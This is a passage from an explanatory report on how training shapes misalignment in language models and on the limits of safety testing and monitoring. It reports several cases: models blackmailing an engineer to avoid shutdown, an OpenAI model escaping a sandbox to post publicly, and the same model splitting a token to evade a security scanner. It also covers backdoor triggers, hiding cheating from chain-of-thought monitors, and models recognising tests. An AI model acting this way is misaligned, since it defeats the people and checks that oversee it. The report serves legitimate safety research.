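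Inoculation prompting worked much better. The developer adds a line to the training prompt that permits the bad behaviour, such as saying that reward hacking is allowed on these coding tasks. The model still learns to hack, but with permission. Anthropic believes that the original training text links cheating with being generally bad, and that the permission interrupts this link. In tests without the permission, the method reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

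It matters whether the prompt permits hacking before a model makes its attempts or only afterwards. In one variant, the researchers rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit hacking, then tuned a model on the result. Misbehaviour still spread, especially on the agent tests.

Anthropic found a similar gap in models it had released. In fictional test scenarios from 2025, models acting as agents, including the Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded this. They now think the main cause was that the great majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tool definitions to those chats substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

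### Narrow tuning with broad effects

The spread from cheating to sabotage is an example of emergent misalignment, in which tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they tuned GPT‑4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. The tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the tuning data contained no examples of these behaviours.

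In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that tuning a model on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects had the same effect as tuning it on insecure code. When they asked a model tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model is never shown a bad answer written by someone else.

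Encouragingly, Wang and colleagues also reported that after tuning on insecure code, further tuning on only 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment on their test questions. They might not have found the same with other prompts. Betley and colleagues had already found that when prompts resembled coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers from GPT‑4o rose from 20% to 65%.

### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

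Dubiński and colleagues tested several such repairs in 2026. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a cue from the harmful training data. They call the result conditional misalignment because the misaligned answers depend on the cue.

| What the model was tuned on | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
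|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT‑4o) | "Fishing trip" in place of "road trip" in one question | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats (GPT‑4o) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT‑4o) | The same Python request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching (GPT‑4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

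The recipes show how a mixture of safe and poisoned examples can teach a model to misbehave only under a certain condition. A model that poisoned every dish would do badly on the 80% of recipes that are safe, and a model that poisoned none would do badly on the rest. Training therefore favours a model that poisons only the fish dishes. It doesn't obviously favour giving bad advice to somebody who is bored on a fishing trip, but the model learned this broader misbehaviour along with the narrow condition.

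When the share of insecure code in the training data fell from 90% to 20%, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the Python cue fell surprisingly little, from 25.0% to 22.3%. Without the cue, models seemed aligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

Further tuning on good chats did far better, and the resulting rate of 0.41% with the cue is arguably a success. That is still about ten times the rate without the cue, and the untuned model gave no such answers. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use. The repair may also wear off. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another paper from the same year in which researchers repeatedly harmed and repaired models. After they corrected for quirks in the datasets, the repair still lowered the rate of misalignment, but it was not durable.

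The classroom row shows that an earlier result held for the prompts tested but not in general. Betley and colleagues had used the same dataset as a control and found no broad misalignment, apparently because there was a legitimate reason for the insecure code. GPT‑4o still showed almost no effect in the new tests, so the result also depends on the model.

Inoculation prompting can create triggers too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default. But telling the models in a prompt that they write insecure code brought some of the misalignment back, as did telling them that they write secure code. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

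One of their experiments used 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to answer in the same unusual format. After this training, models asked to use that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models never or almost never gave the name without an added instruction, but they gave it nearly every time when the training instruction was present. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often triggered it. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Chance had similarly determined how D'Amour and colleagues'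 image classifiers handled damaged photographs. A different inoculation instruction left the behaviour with a much narrower trigger, so these figures aren't necessarily typical.

Inoculation seems to have done so well at Anthropic partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, while most of these experiments used answers from elsewhere. When Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT‑4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT‑4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek‑V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, the researchers imitated these conditions with ordinary tuning on examples and did not run full reinforcement learning. Anthropic's tests also left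 out the inoculation prompt, which was the strongest trigger in these experiments.

### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Tuning can leave a hidden behaviour in place. In the classic demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the behaviour survived tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the failure.

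The researchers planted the behaviour, so their result shows that safety tuning can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training creates one. This failure matters if somebody tampers with the training data.

Later experiments partly address this. In the conditional misalignment experiments, researchers still chose the bad data, but nobody told the model to treat Python formatting as a signal. Anthropic's reward-hacking models were closer to an accidental case, because they learned to cheat from flawed scoring. The gap in Claude 4's safety training was accidental, although it left poor behaviour in a whole class of situations rather than a secret trigger.

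Other evidence suggests that emergent misalignment requires fairly specific data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the effect and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Tuning models on those human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. This is only modestly reassuring, because developers now use a lot of synthetic text. For example, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write much of the safety training data they describe.

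### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During that use, the model did things that the existing evaluations had not captured.

In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, although it was working in a sandbox meant to block outside access. After an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox, got out and posted its submission. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly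 closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and they used it in later records.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It explained, both to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

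Both failures depended on persistence. If every earlier model stopped at the first barrier in a test, the results give little warning of what a model that keeps trying for an hour might do. Approving actions one at a time has a similar weakness, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not.

OpenAI paused access and made four main changes. It turned the incidents into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long jobs, since losing them had been part of the problem. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command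 that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

In this case, the testing step of the management loop missed the problem and the monitoring step caught it, as had happened with GPT‑4o's flattery. Limiting the model's use served its purpose, but it is less clear what OpenAI repaired. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised the company for its pause and candour but objected that the new system mostly catches attempts to get round restrictions and does little to remove the tendency to make them. He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause. The published evidence can't settle whether he is right, because OpenAI gave no figures for how often the retrained model still makes such attempts, and the replay used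 situations that the company already knew about.

OpenAI says that improving the model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That is plausible, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the result depends on how a company does this. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios much like their blackmail tests, the models did better on the tests but not in a separate automated audit. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

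### Penalising what a monitor can see

OpenAI keeps its monitors' flags out of the reward because a model can avoid flags by hiding misconduct as well as by stopping it. Invented numbers show how strong the pull towards hiding can be. A model doing a task can do it honestly, cheat and mention this in its chain of thought, or cheat without mentioning it. Honest work earns 0.6 and cheating earns 1. A monitor reads the chain of thought, catches every admission and subtracts 0.8. With the formula for the ideal tuned model given earlier and $\beta=0.1$, the shares change like this:

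| Behaviour | Share before tuning | Reward | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 0.6 | 47% |
| Cheats and mentions it | 49% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1% | 1.0 | 52% |

Flags fall from 49% of tasks to about 1%, while cheating rises slightly, from 50% to 53%. The penalty does limit cheating, since the model would cheat 98% of the time without it. But almost all of that cheating would be visible, and the developer would know that the scoring needed fixing.

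Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the real effect in 2025, and the company has since had a rule against scoring chains of thought directly. In 2026 it found that it had accidentally broken the rule. OpenAI's report on the mistake, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, explains that some of the models that scored answers during reinforcement learning could also see the reasoning. This affected GPT‑5.4 Thinking, two smaller models, and the Instant models from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.4. OpenAI found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

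Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that assessment. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and a general measure of how well monitors can read the models stayed fairly constant. However, the review notes that this evidence could miss the suppression of a rarely mentioned goal. The faulty scoring affected 1.5% of GPT‑5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and lost reward each time. It might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the general measure. The reviewer thinks such suppression is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't calculate a firm limit because the amount of training is a commercial secret.

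Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. Even keeping the reasoning out of the score may not be enough. Researchers have observed that training on final answers alone can also change what a model writes in its reasoning.

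### When good behaviour carries over

There is now fairly strong evidence that the effects of narrow good training spread, as those of narrow bad training can. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations in which a model has to balance competing considerations, in fields such as health, law and engineering. They rewarded the model for traits such as honesty about uncertainty, fairness, and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was ordinary training. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

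The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three. Some of the gain came with extra caution, as refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the gains remained when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

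A stricter experiment limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests, including ones far from medicine. On a test that gives the model impossible coding tasks and checks whether it cheats, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Much of the benefit of the medical conversations carried over to programming, but the model still cheated a good deal.

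The improvement depended on what the training rewarded. When the training rewarded the traits, scores improved significantly on seven of the ten tests checked. When it used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, there was no significant improvement on any of the ten.

The improved behaviour also seemed harder to undo. When the researchers tuned the model on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08. The same tuning lowered another model's score by 0.36, but that model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from the large amount of training rather than the traits.

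Kutasov and colleagues found that tuning reduced misbehaviour more when the training examples included explanations. Before tuning, their model misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios. Tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did the right thing reduced this to only 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of that kind reduced it to about 1%.

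The researchers then matched that last result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size and much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no temptation to resist and no tools to misuse. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test.

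Released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, though the two models also differ in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) still found leading models from several companies covertly changing code or helping to hide fraud in new simulated scenarios. They had searched deliberately for such failures, and they caution against reading much into how often the failures occurred.

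## How much does a clean test record prove?

Lynch and colleagues found failures in their tests, whereas a developer preparing a release often has a long run of tests without any. Such a run limits how often the model can plausibly fail, but the limit is looser than it sounds and applies only to inputs like those in the tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the assistant from the earlier examples, which answers a million requests a day, passes all of its 10,000 tests. Suppose also that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests it will receive. If it fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

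$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The second step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. After $n$ clean tests, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures a day.

The 95% means that an assistant that fails 300 times a day has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If a company tested 20 versions this bad, one would pass on average, and the company might well release that version because of its perfect record.

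Real tests often break the formula's assumptions. Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from filling names and numbers into 100 templates, and prompts from the same template pass or fail together. Then there are only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. A scorer that catches only 80% of failures raises the limit from 300 failures a day to 375. And if the developer tunes the model until it passes, the formula no longer applies, because the model now fits those particular prompts. The prompt-injection fix described earlier, for example, did well only on its own test.

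### Failure rates too low to test

Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take three million clean tests, which is expensive but possible. That rate would be tolerable for many faults, but not for the most serious ones.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, concluded that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates required of software on which lives depend, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would restart the count.

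They also rejected the idea of solving the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the software. Suppose that each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens once in 10 billion hours. But if one in a hundred of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Checking that such coincidences are rare enough takes about as much testing as checking the combined system directly. The same difficulty arises when one language model monitors another, since language models often make the same mistakes.

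A developer can test an assistant much faster than an aircraft, but testing still has limits. A disaster that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about every 1,000 days with this assistant. Ruling out a rate that high would take three billion tests without a disaster, which is as many requests as the assistant receives in eight years.

### Inputs that the tests left out

So far, the test prompts have been a random sample of real requests. Now suppose that a share $\delta$ of real requests are of a kind that the tests didn't include at all. If $p$ is the limit from the tests, the overall failure rate could be as high as

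$$(1-\delta)\,p+\delta$$

because nothing in the record rules out failure on every request of the untested kind. The table shows what this does to the assistant's daily limit when $\delta$ is 0.1%.

| Clean tests | Failures a day still possible if the tests cover every kind of request | Failures a day still possible if 0.1% of requests are of an untested kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,997 |
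| 10,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1,030 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1,003 |

More tests of the old kind can't bring the limit below 1,000, but a few hundred tests of the new kind can. If the assistant passes 300 of these without a failure, the rule of three limits its failure rate on the new kind of request to 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 it receives each day. The overall limit then falls from 1,300 to about 310. (Each part of this limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.) To run these tests, however, the developer has to know which kind of request is missing.

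The limit is also pessimistic. A model that handles 10,000 varied requests well will usually handle most unfamiliar ones, but estimating how many requires some theory. Stanovsky and colleagues compare this with drug trials. Pharmacology gives reasons to expect that the right dose depends on weight, so a trial can include patients of different weights, and its results tell doctors something about future patients of similar weight. Nobody has a comparable list of the features of a prompt that affect how well a language model responds.

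### Two imaginary models with perfect records

A thought experiment shows how much depends on the way testers choose the prompts. A look-up table that stored a correct answer to each of the 10,000 test prompts and nothing else would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question. Someone testing it for dangerous knowledge of biology would wrongly conclude that it could help with new problems in the field.

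The second is a model that recognises test prompts and sends them to a well-behaved component, but sends every other prompt to a component that behaves badly. It passes every safety test and then misbehaves in use.

Current models almost certainly don't work like either of these, but the test record can't show that, because it would look the same if they did. Anyone who rules out the two hypothetical models is relying on something other than the test results, such as beliefs about what training tends to produce. People who disagree about training can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model is safe.

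Prompts written after training would expose the look-up table, but not necessarily the second model, which might detect that these are tests too. Exposing the second model requires prompts that it can't distinguish from real requests. A random sample of real requests would be ideal, but an unreleased model hasn't received any.

### Srivastava's limits on black-box testing

Srivastava (2026) formalizes the second thought experiment in a preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. He describes a model with a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. Triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones. On all other inputs, the model's outputs exactly match those of a safe model. Every output has a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs.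 The evaluator sees only outputs and has no access to real traffic.

In passive testing, the evaluator takes $m$ random test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the sample contains no triggers. The safe and unsafe models then give identical results, so the evaluator has to make the same estimate for both, even though their true losses differ by at least $\delta L$. Whatever the estimate is, it must be wrong by at least half that difference on average across the two models. Srivastava's proof uses a slightly looser argument, with a quarter instead of a half, and gives

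$$\text{average error}\ge\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for whichever of the two models the evaluator judges worse. If $m\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6, the last factor is at least 5/6, so the error is at least $\frac{5}{24}\delta L$, or about $0.208\,\delta L$.

Suppose triggers make up 0.1% of the assistant's real requests but only one in 100,000 test prompts, and the unsafe version fails on every trigger. Ten thousand random tests have a 90% chance of containing no triggers. The assistant fails either zero or 1,000 times a day, depending on the version, and any method of estimating that number from the outputs will have an average error of at least 208 a day in at least one of the two cases.

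Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Such a mismatch can be quite ordinary, and an engineer who thinks of snow can address it by testing the car in snow.

The preprint therefore also considers adaptive testing, in which the evaluator can choose any input and use earlier outputs to decide what to try next. Srivastava scatters the triggers so randomly that every new input has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one, however cleverly the evaluator chooses. The worst-case error is then at least

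$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the assistant's numbers, this is only about two failures a day. The abstract that Srivastava submitted on 19 February gave a larger bound for adaptive testing, $\delta L/16$, or about 62 failures a day. The text dated 20 February has the smaller bound and explains that triggers scattered this randomly are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests, so this construction can't make them common in one and rare in the other.

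Srivastava uses cryptography to do both. Each input contains a puzzle and a proposed solution, and the switch turns on only if the solution is right. Whoever supplies the real inputs has a secret key that makes the puzzles easy, so every real input can be a trigger. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding a trigger in any practical amount of time. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the evaluator can work backwards, by picking a solution and computing the puzzle that goes with it. The setup might describe a saboteur who has planted a secret trigger, but it doesn't describe ordinary users, because they don't have a secret key.

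These bounds describe worst cases for specially constructed models. Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have such a switch, so they can't be used to estimate how often any actual model fails. But they do show that a black-box test can miss a dangerous model, however clever the evaluator is.

### Forecasting from near misses

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refused in the test might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measured it by running a prompt many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful answer.

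Small probabilities add up. If users send 10,000 prompts and each has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The worst prompts usually carry most of the risk, and Jones and colleagues found that their elicitation probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, roughly,

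$$-\ln Q(n)=A\,n^{-k}$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers estimated them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They had some reason to expect this pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.0045% and one in 1,000 reaches 0.67%. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 10 and 5, so $-\ln Q$ halves when $n$ increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, it falls to 2.5 for one prompt in 10,000, a probability of 8%, and to 1.25 for one in 100,000, a probability of 29%. The developer may have seen no harmful answers in the test, but should expect users who send 100,000 prompts to find one that produces a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

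To test their method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used up to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

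The method also worked reasonably well for power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, where the researchers varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions. But a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do with real tools. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular assistant might receive a million times as many. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. If a model, like one in the previous section, misbehaves only when somebody mentions a fishing trip, the worst prompts in a test without fishing trips may give no hint of it.

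In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would choose a particular next token when the probability was too low to measure by ordinary sampling. One of their two types of method, importance sampling, draws more of the prompts that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose an assistant fails on 40% of prompts that contain a certain word and on no others, and one prompt in a million contains that word. Ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million prompts on average to find one failure. If the evaluator puts the word in half of 1,000 prompts, about 200 fail. Prompts with the word are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in real use, so dividing the 20% failure rate by 500,000 gives the correct overall rate of 0.4 in a million.

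In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling works only if the evaluator knows how likely every prompt is. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they used artificial prompts, but nobody can calculate it for real users' requests.

An evaluator who only wants to find failures can search for them without making this correction. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power for this search. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these auditing agents found models using credentials that belonged to others, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. But Jones and colleagues point out that an evaluator searching for failures can find ones too rare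 to matter in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three can't be used to convert that result into a failure rate.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release using conversations that users had with its predecessor. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known types of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to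 see whether the forecast was right.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT‑5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT‑5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, made up of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got the direction right in seven. That test can show how a model copes with difficult prompts, but it gives a distorted picture of ordinary use.

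The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but not better on average. It did better in the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in eight of them.

The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At the assistant's million requests a day, that would be 352 cases instead of the expected 17. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live system rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a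 factor of about 2.5.

Calculator hacking is also the researchers' best evidence that the audit can find new faults. It first appeared with GPT‑5.1, and a simulation would have revealed it before the release. But this is a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers describe the evidence as limited.

Replayed conversations are much closer than hand-written tests to the random sample that the rule of three requires, but they still miss some kinds of request. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, so the nurse's question about the dose in her spreadsheet would not have been in the sample. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model didn't have.

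The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. Behaviour that rare could still occur up to five times a day in the assistant. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions have effects. A new model might try to delete a file or query a server, and doing so on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. In an experiment with its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then had to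 tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public chat logs as a possible substitute. The logs tested were from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is good enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but only slightly useful for comparing models. Forecasts of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time.

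### Models that recognise a test

The imaginary model that sends test prompts to a special component has a milder real counterpart. Many models can recognise a test, and some adjust their behaviour to what they think it measures. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways for GPT‑5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable models:

| Measure | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
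|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| The model's chain of thought says that it is in an alignment test | 26.80% | 1.20% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| The model's chain of thought discusses grading or oversight | 61.87% | 76.03% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. The separate copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

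The first measure shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it wondered about this during the task. The other two miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. The low figures are encouraging, but they come from simulated conversations. When a model works as an agent, a single inconsistency in the invented tool responses can reveal that the scenario is artificial, according to Infobae.

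Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task, and found that it became more common while the company was training o3 and later models to be more capable. Its system card for GPT‑6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT‑6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it.

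It is harder to establish whether this changes behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that new training had cut the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the trained models might also have become better at recognising tests. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and the test scores alone can't show how much.

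The most recent figures show the opposite pattern. On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. According to Infobae, in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

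Hsu and Arnesen think that the models' guesses about the purpose of the test partly explain this. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. This is a correlation, and a model may guess wrongly more often in cases that are difficult anyway. The test cases also matched the real cases only approximately.

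A developer who relied on this test would have overestimated how often the models ignore warnings. But OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for choosing between models.

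## Can unusual inputs be detected before the output is trusted?

Detectors can often catch inputs that look nothing like the training data. They are much less reliable on inputs that resemble familiar ones but need a different answer.

Detection is appealing because nobody has to predict how the model will fail. Software scores how unfamiliar the input is before anyone relies on the answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system can refuse, switch to a simpler method or ask a person. The nurse who asks about a dose in Swahili would then reach a pharmacist instead of getting the model's guess.

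### Four ways to score an input

Researchers have developed most detectors on image classifiers. These networks give each picture a raw score for every possible class, then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

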